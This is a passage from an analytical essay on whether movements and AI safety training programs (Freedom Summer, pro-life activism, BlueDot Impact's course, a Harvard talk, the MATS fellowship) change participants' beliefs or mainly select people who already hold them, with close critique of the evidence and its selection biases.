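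This is better evidence that an experience changed people than almost anything in the research on professional schools, which usually had no comparison group of people who were accepted but didn't attend. The difference was also still there after two decades. It should have faded long before then if the volunteers had merely adjusted to life among activists for a summer.

However, the groups were less alike at the start than one would want. Solidarities describes them as very similar except that the no-shows had fewer connections to others involved in the project. But the application forms showed that participants had also been more active in civil rights beforehand, and people who have been active tend to stay active. The difference in connections is also a problem, because McAdam found that the volunteers who were still active in the 1980s had stronger ties to organizations and to other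 activists than those who were not. So the participants started with more of what seems to keep people active. A student with many activist friends in the spring of 1964 might have stayed in politics even if they had missed the summer.

Regression can adjust for these differences only as well as the application forms measured them. Two friends could look the same on an application even if one brought up politics every week and the other never did.

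Comparing volunteers with no-shows also depends on why the no-shows withdrew. Students whose parents forbade them to go would be much like the volunteers in outlook, but those who had begun to doubt the project might have drifted away from activism anyway. A no-show group probably contains both kinds of student, in proportions that are hard to determine twenty years later.

The follow-up also included only 212 of the 720 participants in the earlier study (29 percent) and 118 of the 241 no-shows (49 percent). People who had stayed in the movement may have been easier to trace and more willing to answer questions about Freedom Summer. If that was truer of participants than of no-shows, the survey would overstate the gap between the two groups.

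Even if the summer caused the later activism, it may have done so through friendships rather than by changing what people believed. The volunteers left Mississippi knowing many other activists. Someone with such friends hears about the next campaign, has people to go with, and finds it awkward to refuse, even without any further change of mind. McAdam's finding about ties in the 1980s fits this explanation well, but it also fits the idea that the summer changed people's values and that those with changed values kept their activist friends. One could test between these explanations by checking whether volunteers who lost touch with the others for some accidental reason, such as a job abroad, had moved back toward the opinions of the no-shows.

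### A program whose no-shows did more

McAdam later made a similar comparison for Teach For America, which places graduates as teachers in schools in poor areas for two years. This time, people who had turned down a place did the most community service in later life, according to Hamilton College's report of a lecture he gave, *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*.

One explanation is that two hard years in a classroom used up some people's enthusiasm or left them feeling that they had done their share. Freedom Summer also sent people home to a growing movement with plenty for them to do, and Teach For America had no obvious equivalent. Alternatively, the people who declined Teach For America may already have been the more committed group, because they had found another way to serve that suited them better. Comparing participants with these no-shows would make the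 program look worse than it was, whereas comparing them with no-shows who had lost interest would make it look better.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on what else people could have done. An applicant who declines one AI safety fellowship to take another is very different from one who has stopped worrying about AI, and a study that grouped them together as no-shows would be hard to interpret.

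### Going along first and deciding later

The Freedom Summer study begins after applicants had made up their minds, but Ziad Munson's *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008) starts earlier. Munson, a sociologist, collected life histories from 82 anti-abortion activists in four American cities and also talked to non-activists. The political scientist Jon Shields reports in his Christianity Today review, *The Accidental Activists* (2010), that only 13 percent of the activists were "self starters" whose convictions had led them to contact an organization on their own.

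The others came into contact with the movement more or less by accident. One woman first attended a legislative hearing on abortion because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to go. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson says what first brings people in is usually "pretty banal and ordinary". Many went to a rally with a roommate, neighbor or relative without really knowing what it was about.

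Daniel Cere described Munson's sequence in a 2009 review for Commonweal, a Catholic magazine. It begins with a turning point, such as a move, a divorce, a first child or retirement, which leaves people open to new commitments. Those with strong views against abortion but settled lives rarely became activists. During the turning point, the person meets someone from the movement through work, family, church or friends. They then take part in an activity such as a meeting, a protest or a shift at a pregnancy center, mostly to do things with other people. They develop clear and detailed beliefs about abortion only after that, and finally become full participants.

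The historian Keith Cassidy (2022), in *As Through a Glass, Darkly*, calls this Munson's most startling finding, since most people assume that activists join the movement because of ideas they already hold. The finding also applies partly to religion. Christianity Today reports that one in five of the activists found their faith while they were becoming involved or afterwards. Munson has also argued that religious belief can't be what turns people into activists, because so few devout people ever protest (Medical Xpress, 2019). This shows only that belief is not enough, so devout people could still be much more likely to protest than others.

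Reports differ on how many activists had yet to be convinced. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* says that 23 percent were pro-choice and 20 percent undecided when they attended their first event, which would be about 35 of the 82. Christianity Today says that approximately half were ambivalent or pro-choice before they took part. Lehigh University quotes Munson saying that almost one in four had been pro-choice "at some point in their lives before their mobilization", which could include people who changed their minds before their first event.

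On any of these figures, around half or more of the activists already opposed abortion to some degree when they started, although Munson describes the attitudes people typically began with as "underdeveloped, incoherent, and inconsistent". Most of the American public, by contrast, belongs to what activists call the "mushy middle". So the people who became activists were probably more opposed to abortion than their neighbors from the beginning, and some selection by belief had already taken place.

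Perhaps the best evidence that joining shapes belief is how newcomers' vague views developed. Munson divides the movement into four "streams": lobbying for laws, direct action such as sit-ins outside clinics, help for individual pregnant women, and public education. Activists in one stream rarely work with those in another, and they give different reasons for opposing abortion. People who help pregnant women stress the harm they think abortion does to women, while those in politics argue in terms of civil rights. If newcomers mostly enter whichever stream a friend belongs to and later give that stream's reasons, they probably learned those reasons there. The argument would be weaker if many newcomers tried several streams and settled in the one that matched what they already thought.

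### The people who went along once

The activists Munson interviewed had all stayed in the movement. His figures therefore show what activists were like when they began, but not what usually happens to people who attend an event, which can be very different.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who go to a first event with a friend, 900 are unconvinced and 100 already oppose abortion. If 2 percent of the unconvinced and 20 percent of the opponents eventually become activists, there will be 18 activists who started out unconvinced and 20 who started out opposed. A researcher who interviewed all 38 would find that 47 percent had been unconvinced at their first event, which is close to what Munson found. Yet 98 percent of the unconvinced would not have become activists, and the opponents would have been ten times as likely to become activists as the unconvinced.

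These numbers are invented, and the true rates could be much higher, but they show that Munson's result is compatible with belief mattering a great deal. Climate Advocacy Lab draws on his work to advise climate campaigners that action is the best way to create awareness, not the other way around. Supporting that advice would require knowing how many undecided people came along once and never returned.

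It is also unclear what changed the minds of those who stayed. A person at a rally is taking part in something, but is also among friends and hearing speeches. Cere, in Commonweal, thinks Munson makes the first activities sound too much like mere company, when they also invite newcomers to see themselves as members of the group. Some newcomers may have been convinced by arguments they had never considered. Action came before belief in all of these cases, but being persuaded by an argument is a different kind of influence from wanting to keep one's friends.

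Munson also had to rely on memory, which carries the same risks as converts' stories about their past. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (2017), a systematic review of what activism does to people, notes how difficult it is for researchers to reach participants before they become involved. One way around this is to start with a population in which some people are likely to become activists. For *Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate Impact of College Activism* (2022), researchers surveyed a class of college students over six years, from before college until after it. Such a study records people's opinions before anybody knows who will join.

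### Easy and costly first steps

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern very different first steps. McAdam distinguishes low-risk, low-cost activism from the high-risk, high-cost kind. Someone with no particular opinion can spend an afternoon at a rally with a roommate. Freedom Summer took months and could get a volunteer killed, so one would expect nearly all applicants to be convinced already.

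Freedom Summer applicants may also have gone through something like Munson's sequence earlier. Many had taken part in civil rights activities before 1964, and the forms do not show why they first got involved. Some could have gone to a picket with a friend, come to care about the cause and applied to go to Mississippi two years later. McAdam's data would then show strong conviction before they joined the project, even though it developed after they joined the movement. It is harder to imagine that Munson's undecided activists were already convinced before they joined, unless they misremembered.

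If the two movements differ because joining one required more commitment than joining the other, a short introductory course in AI safety should attract more undecided people than a full-time fellowship does. Researchers who began with fellowship applicants could easily conclude that belief comes first, because they would miss whatever had happened to those applicants in a reading group a year earlier.

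### Ties that hold people back

In both studies, personal ties appear to draw people in. But most people have ties to many others, few of whom are activists. In a 1993 article revisiting the Freedom Summer applicants, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen criticized earlier research for overlooking this. A student might have had a close friend who was going to Mississippi and parents terrified by the idea. Researchers who counted only the friend would think the student was likely to go.

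McAdam and Paulsen argued that ties encourage activism when they support an identity that matters to the person and connect that identity to the movement. For example, a student who identified primarily as a Christian could be influenced more by a minister who described the project as a Christian duty than by several friends who were going for political reasons. A minister who thought the church should keep out of politics could have the opposite effect, even if the student was just as close to him. On this view, researchers learn little from how many people someone is close to unless they also know what those people think of the movement.

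This fits Greil and Rudy's finding that weak outside ties mattered mainly for joining stigmatized groups. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can always explain why someone stayed home by finding a person who disapproved. McAdam and Paulsen's version is testable only if researchers ask about approval and disapproval before people decide.

*Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (1999) tested McAdam's model on another dangerous campaign, that of Nicaragua Exchange, an American solidarity organization that sent volunteers to Nicaragua during the war there in the 1980s. The study confirmed that personal ties mattered, but raised doubts about whether belonging to organizations has any effect beyond that of personal ties. It also raised doubts about "biographical availability", the idea that people take part when they have few obligations such as a full-time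 job or a family.

Biographical availability is also a problem for Munson's account. Commonweal uses the phrase for Munson's turning points, which include getting married and having a first child. In McAdam's sense, these make a person less available, since a new parent has less free time and more to lose. A new baby might still make someone think about abortion for the first time, or lead them to meet other parents who already do. But "availability" is then the wrong word, because the turning point works by changing what people care about or whom they meet. And if marriage, divorce, a new job and retirement all count as turning points, most people will have had one recently, so finding one in nearly every activist's story would not be surprising.

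The Nicaragua study also argues that McAdam's model gives too little weight to people's ability to get around obstacles. A volunteer with a job can ask for leave, and one with children can persuade a grandmother to look after them. This affects how to interpret the other results. Someone who quit a job to go would appear in the data as having no job, and a researcher might conclude that they went because they had free time, when they had made the time because they wanted so much to go.

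## An introductory AI safety course: who changed plans and who already meant to join

If easy first steps attract undecided people, an introductory AI safety course should have many of them. There are unusually clear counts for the 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. BlueDot Impact now runs the course, which has changed a lot since then. The 2022 organizers knew what applicants were doing and planning when they applied, and about two years later they looked up what the people they accepted had gone on to do.

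Newcomers to the original Cambridge reading group often couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, so the organizers worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, on a curriculum to prepare them. Participants spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on readings and small-group discussion. One organizer recalled that most had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before applying. Joining the course was a far easier step than going to Mississippi, but it took more commitment than spending an afternoon at a rally with a roommate.

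### Where the 2022 participants ended up

The organizers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. They estimated that 18 of the people they accepted were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed alumni and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They found 123 people doing such work roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start.

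They then checked what these 105 had written on their application forms. Eighty-five had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or not planned a career.

| Situation of the people offered a place | Number | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when they applied | 18 | 5% |
| Entered the field later, having said they wanted to | 85 | 25% |
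| Entered the field later, having expressed no such interest | 20 | 6% |
| No full-time AI safety work found by early 2024 | 219 | 64% |

Of the new entrants, 81 percent already wanted to join the field before the course began. The share of the whole cohort working in AI safety rose from 5 percent to 37 percent according to the organizers, though by their own counts the final figure is 36 percent. Judging by the application forms, about 6 percent of the cohort entered the field after changing direction, so the rise alone could wrongly suggest that the course converted almost a third of the students.

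The true effect on careers could be larger or smaller than that. Some of the 85 may have sounded more committed than they were because they wanted a place on the course. The organizers knew of this problem, and after an earlier round in 2021 they asked participants on the final feedback form how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. Respondents reported an average increase of 10 percent. But only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the form, and people who have just finished a course may misremember their earlier plans, much as religious converts reinterpret their past.

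Many people also never act on their plans, like most of the Wisconsin law students who had been interested in reform work. Without the course, some of the 85 might have taken other jobs. In the organizers' survey, they said they had found suitable roles sooner and were better equipped for them, which would be a benefit even for someone who was certain to enter the field eventually.

The published counts don't show how many of the 219 people who did not enter the field had also wanted to, so one can't calculate how often the course redirected people who arrived with other plans. Of the 324 people not already in the field, anywhere from 20 to 239 could have expressed no interest in joining it. If the number was 239, about 8 percent of them entered. If it was 60, a third did, which would be a much more impressive result.

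The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 if all 342 are counted as students. That is roughly £1,400 per new entrant if the course gets credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it gets credit only for the 20. Even £7,500 might be good value, but a funder comparing the course with other ways of recruiting people would want to know which figure is more accurate.

### What the counts leave out

The organizers did not report what happened to the roughly 108 applicants who received no offer, although they had asked applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile. Among accepted applicants who were not already in the field, 32 percent had entered it by early 2024. If nearly the same share of rejected applicants had entered, the course probably had little effect on whether people joined. If only a few had, the course might have had a large effect, or the organizers might have been good at picking people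 who would succeed.

Comparing participants with no-shows, as McAdam did, would have reduced this problem, but the organizers didn't reliably record attendance in 2022 because they relied on a form that facilitators mostly ignored. The 342 may therefore include people who never came to a session, and nobody can now separate them from those who came every week. BlueDot Impact has since begun to track attendance, so it could probably make this comparison for later courses.

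The organizers judged for themselves what would have happened without the course, by comparing participants' plans in January 2022 with what they went on to do and by reading their survey answers. They believed that most of the 20 would not otherwise be working in AI safety, although their conclusion drops the word "most". They had an obvious interest in the answer, and participants who made friends on the course or found a job through it may have given it too much credit. ChatGPT also came out in late 2022 and put advanced AI regularly in the news. A person with no thought of such a career in January 2022 could easily have had one by 2024 without taking any course.

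Even a perfect estimate of the course's effect on careers would not show whether it changed anyone's beliefs. Its organizers wanted to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work on it and help them find opportunities. The 105 could include a software engineer who had worried about AI for years and learned only which organizations were hiring, and would leave out a doctor who became convinced that catastrophe was likely but stayed in medicine.

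### BlueDot Impact's later figures

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact was advertising that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 AI safety programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and criticized this figure because BlueDot did not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. None of the 17 programs had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants.

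The new 25 percent figure also can't show whether the course has become more or less effective since 2022. The earlier 36 percent was a share of everyone who received an offer, including people already in the field, and was based on their work about two years later. The 25 percent is a share of only those who finished a course, and is based on what they did within six months.

The 25 percent figure is harder to interpret given the size of the field. BlueDot Impact says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be a large part of the field. The 25 percent may describe only recent graduates, or "impactful" may cover many jobs outside AI safety, such as those in biosecurity, which BlueDot Impact also teaches.

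BlueDot Impact's *About us* mostly reports the organization's size, which doesn't show which graduates changed plans and which already meant to join the field. It lists $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. For 2025 it mentions the launch of monthly courses and $25 million in new funding, but not how many graduates changed careers.

BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into AI safety, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a course. If a graduate takes a grant and then finds work in the field, the money may have mattered more than the course. The lottery at New York University's law school showed that even the form of financial aid can affect which jobs people take.

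Admission has also become more selective. In 2022 the organizers offered places to 76 percent of applicants. According to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, from April 2026, BlueDot Impact now rejects more than half of applicants to its general course. It looks for people who are "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs or talking to people in the field, and tells them to consider whether they will act fully on the course within six months. Even if a program that selected people this way taught them nothing, many of them would probably have new roles six months later.

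There are signs that the course also selects people by belief. BlueDot Impact addresses its course page to readers who have seen some essays and talks and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". It sends people who have not yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour online course first. Many people who go on to the longer course have probably made up their minds about the basic problem, so researchers looking for undecided people would do better to start with the short one.

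Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who were just accepted with people who narrowly missed a place, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be very similar. Most fellowships are too small to run this comparison alone, but size should be less of a problem for BlueDot Impact because it has enough applicants.

A comparison with rejected applicants should include only those who were nearly accepted. In a post about its governance course, BlueDot Impact (2026) wrote that it was rejecting about 75 percent of applicants, most of whom it thought were good candidates applying to the wrong course. Some wanted to help their company comply with the European Union's AI Act. Few of these people would have gone into AI safety anyway, so comparing participants with them would make the course look more effective than it was.

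A reader who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, a similar program, objected that a comparison at the cutoff would never include the three best participants, whom the reader expected to matter more than all the others combined. Another reader suggested that one or two people might account for much of a program's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have found a way into the field without help. That seems plausible, but the comparison cannot test it because it leaves those applicants out.

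### A survey before and after a talk

Studies of careers cannot show how training affects AI risk beliefs, meaning people's views on how likely and how soon AI could cause a catastrophe and how much this matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

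About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of them. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent. The average, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it.

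Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median went from 50 percent to 70 percent, which makes the change sound much larger. With only seven ranges to choose from, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers.

How much people changed their plans depended on how much they had already heard about AI safety. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

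| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the self-described experts moved up. Two moved down, which is too few to show that the event tended to reassure experts. One would expect the pattern among the others if people were responding sensibly to arguments, because an argument should have less effect on someone who has heard it before. One would also expect it if newcomers were easier to sway with a good speech.

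Kestin and Soares favor the first explanation, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. This does little to distinguish the two explanations, since someone carried away by a speaker would probably feel more confident too. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, among those who had heard only a little beforehand. It is not obvious that discussing such a difficult question for an hour should make a newcomer more certain.

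The groups arrived with similar estimates of the risk, despite differing in how familiar they were with it. This is a little surprising, because if hearing the case once permanently raised people's estimates by 12 points, those who had heard a lot about it should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps such increases fade, or later counterarguments cancel them out. Or newcomers may have come to a talk with that title only if they were already unusually worried. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard several new arguments might have decided that they had known less than they thought.

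The study had no control group, and the second survey came little more than an hour after the first. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. A survey months later would better test whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and Kestin was the moderator. Their involvement probably had little effect on the counts, but it is a reason to interpret them carefully.

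### Agreement before the talk began

The audience also rated the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent afterwards, a net change of about two people. In other surveys, 70 percent of American voters (YouGov, July 2023) and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement.

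After the event, agreement in the audience was 26 points higher than among voters in the poll, but it had already been 23 points higher before Soares spoke. The gap with the undergraduates was 53 points before the event and 56 afterwards. Someone who surveyed the audience only as they left could easily have concluded that the talk had persuaded them, when almost everyone had already agreed before it began.

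These comparisons are rough. AI advanced a great deal between the polls and the event, and public opinion may have changed with it. But even if agreement among voters had risen to 85 percent by March 2026, the gap before the talk would have been 8 points, still larger than the 3-point increase during it. The undergraduate survey is less comparable, because only four of the 89 were undergraduates and about half worked outside universities.

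The small rise is also weak evidence that the talk had little effect, since agreement could have risen by 7 points at most. The share who agreed strongly had more room to rise, and it went from 73 to 85 percent. Earlier books or talks may have convinced the people who already agreed, since more than 80 percent of the group had heard at least a moderate amount about the subject before.

Agreement that a risk should be a priority also combines a forecast with a value judgment, and a more detailed questionnaire could help separate the two. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading. The survey distinguished doubts about whether AI safety deserves priority from technical doubts about whether AGI is feasible. A similar survey at the start and end of an introductory course would show much more than a count of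 later jobs.

### What participants said about longer courses

A course of 25 hours or more is very different from an hour's talk, and the available evidence about participants' beliefs is mostly what they have chosen to say. In a forum thread started by a participant called Clifford, one person who had taken the alignment course had hoped for more discussion of whether AI really threatened humanity's survival, but said there was little, "so it didn't change my mind much". Another participant wanted more counterarguments to the usual case for AI risk.

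If these comments are typical, the course at that time was a little like the evangelical seminary, which mostly developed a belief that students already held. It could still affect what they did. A third participant became much more motivated to work on AI during the course, mainly because it made the problem more concrete, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events.

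Discussion groups may also influence people in ways that the readings do not. After the 2021 round, some participants told the organizers that meeting others who took AI risk seriously had helped them feel it was a real concern rather than science fiction. This resembles what Lofland and Stark called accepting the opinions of one's friends. Being influenced in this way can be rational, since other people's views can be evidence, especially if they know more. But everyone in the group had chosen to take a course on AI safety, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

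*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by its head teaching assistant, describes a research seminar that attracted 274 expressions of interest and took about 70 students. Applicants had to reproduce a published result to get in. Some students said afterwards that they felt better informed but had not radically changed their general position, and some said the course had confirmed interests they already had. Others, particularly those early in their careers, became more interested in safety research.

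Only 21 of 69 students answered the organizers' form, and the assistant used ChatGPT to summarize the answers, so it is unclear how many held each view. Respondents expressed fairly strong demand for more encouragement to challenge contested claims in AI safety research. A few also felt that recording nearly every session had discouraged candid discussion. Students who kept their doubts to themselves because of the recording would have seemed to their classmates to agree.

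## The MATS fellowship: mentors, admission and research outlook

People in an introductory course mostly learn alongside other beginners. Research fellows work for someone with a reputation in the field, whose opinion of them may decide whether they get a job. If AI safety programs do change how people think, the change should be larger in a fellowship, but also harder to measure because mentors choose their fellows.

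### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS ran its summer 2026 program from June through August and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort so far, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Most fellows go to Berkeley and the rest to London. They receive $1,250 a week, housing or a housing stipend, and catered lunches and dinners, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Fellows therefore share meals as well as an office.

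MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentors and more frequent contact by message. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with strategy and obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. In recent cohorts, roughly 80 percent of those who applied for the funded extension received it.

Mentors differ in how much they let fellows decide. One group working on cybersecurity benchmarks sets the project's direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. A mentor in AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted) proposes several projects but will listen to other ideas. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors with a joint application, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch dozens of projects. Fellows spend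 about a week trying some out and then state their preferences. Whoever pitched a fellow's project becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The most detailed account of MATS admission is *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a collection of 31 analyses from May 2026. It has no byline and is not on MATS's main website, but it is almost certainly MATS's own work. It uses internal application records, recommends changes for the next cohort, and cites a memo by Chris Ackerman, a MATS research manager. It also mentions a colleague called Sanyu, and Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to his MATS staff page. A reference to notes saved to "project memory" suggests that an AI tool helped to write the collection. Some of its written conclusions don't match its tables, and I would trust the tables more.

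Applicants began with a general form that took an hour or two and was due on January 18, according to MATS's guide for applicants. They described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. A language model rejected people who clearly fell short, and then scored the others against written criteria. (MATS could disqualify applicants for using a language model to write their answers.) In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, the formula was

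score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S,

where R is research skill, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. The multiplier m was 1 if the applicant's research experience was directly relevant to the work they were applying for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. An excellent researcher from a distant field therefore lost 40 percent of the credit for research skill. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also favors people who already work on something close to the mentor's subject.

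Those who scored well enough applied to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors reviewed the applications, gave some people tests or interviews, and ranked those they wanted. The table gives the numbers from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
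| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received an invitation to a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models), used a separate process. He planned to take about 32 candidates into a five-week online program in February and then choose some of them for the full fellowship, according to a 2025 mailing-list announcement, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 of Nanda's trainees failed MATS's central screening, but streams still ranked 57 percent of them, mostly through Nanda's own process. Training may have improved them, or Nanda may have noticed abilities that a written application couldn't show.

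### Agreement before the first day

MATS also selected people partly by their views. It asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that MATS wants to know whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Mentors ranked 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference (average score about 95), compared with 3.8 percent of the fifth who agreed least (average about 41).

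Selection raised the average agreement score by an estimated 8 points or so, from roughly 69 among all applicants to roughly 77 among those whom mentors ranked. This estimate assumes that the ranked applicants in each fifth were typical of that fifth. The gap existed before the fellowship began.

People who have read more about AI safety are probably more likely both to give the expected ranking and to be useful on a project, so mentors may not have been favoring agreement itself. The MATS analysis concludes that most of the effect came from screening before mentors saw the applications, but its figures don't show this clearly. In the whole pool, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65 percent of the time. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the figure is 61 percent, and the margins of error overlap.

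Ackerman's memo argued for filtering more aggressively on this kind of commitment. MATS has good reason to do so if it fears training people who will use their skills to make AI more powerful instead of safer. But applicants can learn a reference ranking from an introductory course, or guess it, so stricter filtering would reward anticipatory socialization and make fellows' agreement even weaker evidence that the fellowship had persuaded them.

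Many successful applicants already had ties to the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2 percent of the others. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that repeat applicants also did better than first-time applicants (15.2 percent against 6.2 percent), although much of that difference had disappeared by the time mentors reviewed applications. Repeat applicants may have improved since their last attempt. They had also shown that they would keep trying after a rejection, a kind of commitment that most surveys of belief would miss.

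Applicants also choose mentors, in a process MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream, and 66 joined one of their top three. So if a mentor and a fellow agree in August about which research matters, the fellow may have applied because the mentor's papers had already convinced them. Or the mentor may have picked the applicant who seemed to think most clearly, which often means the one who thinks like the mentor. They may also have persuaded each other during the summer.

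Comparing the fellows of different mentors does not solve this problem. Interpretability streams emphasized mathematics, while control and oversight streams preferred software engineering and soft skills. If fellows from different streams later disagree about what good research looks like, they may have already disagreed when they arrived.

### What alumni credit

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni about what they had done since the program and how it had helped. It received 123 responses, and the published analysis covers 106 of them. The benefit alumni mentioned most often was improved research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and individual support from MATS staff (13).

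Skill is the most frequent single answer, though its lead (32 to 30) is too small to matter. The written summary, however, says that alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials. That claim would be more defensible if it combined resumes, connections and references, which together have 75 mentions, although the same person could have given more than one of these answers. In an older survey, from 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs also mentioned skill more often than credentials when asked how MATS had helped them get jobs (49 percent against 38 percent).

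The 2025 survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Someone who had a disappointing summer and went back to ordinary software work has little reason to respond. The employer figures are also hard to believe. Of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94 percent reportedly work at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI company. A safety team at Anthropic might count as both, but numbers this high suggest that MATS miscoded the answers.

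None of the published answers is about beliefs. A fellow whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled over the summer would have to choose "other", which received six mentions. The survey therefore provides some evidence that MATS helps people's careers, at least in their own opinion, but almost none about whether it changes their beliefs.

MATS's website says that 75 percent of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but MATS admitted them partly because they wanted to do this work.

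### What a mentor might pass on

Mentors might influence a fellow's research taste, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Like senior doctors on a ward, they can do this without formal teaching. A fellow who brings a week's results to a meeting will notice which graph the mentor wants to discuss. One mentor, Arthur Conmy, tells applicants that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. He expects to supply some of the direction himself.

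But MATS also selects for research taste. Many empirical streams asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people. Mentors ranked 47 percent of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them. The test scores were almost uncorrelated with scores from the central formula, so the test probably measured something a resume doesn't show. Fellows who have good taste after the program may therefore have had it when they applied.

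The case for influence is stronger for the choice of problem, because mentors often decide what fellows work on. Thomas Larsen, a former fellow quoted on the MATS website, had been studying a mathematical theory because he liked math. He had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important, and he says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the problem. MATS chose to publish this testimonial, and other fellows may have kept the interests they came with, but it describes the kind of change that a record of jobs or publications would not show.

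Fellows may also keep working on a problem without believing it is the most important one. After twelve weeks on AI control, a fellow has a draft paper on the subject, a reference from a control researcher and a good chance of funding to continue. They would lose some of that by changing subject. If many fellows stay in their mentor's area, this shows that mentors affect careers, but not necessarily opinions.

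Nanda's stream shows how a mentor's change of mind can reach newcomers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer AI models and toward solving problems more directly relevant to making AGI go well. Nanda's description of his summer 2026 stream takes the same approach. He has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, so his judgment can affect what many new researchers do.

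Applications to Nanda's stream were open when the post appeared and closed on December 23. Applicants had three weeks to read his reasons, and those who disagreed could apply elsewhere. Some may also have adopted his view because they wanted a place.

Fellows might also learn standards of evidence, which differ between streams. Conmy's fellows test interpretability techniques against simpler baseline methods, so they learn to distrust a clever technique that does no better than a simple one. A mentor in agent foundations, which studies the mathematics and philosophy of AI agents, wants people who can produce and evaluate proofs and tell which assumptions are interesting. Each standard can be correct for its own problems, but a fellow who has learned only one might apply it to the other kind of work and dismiss that work unfairly.

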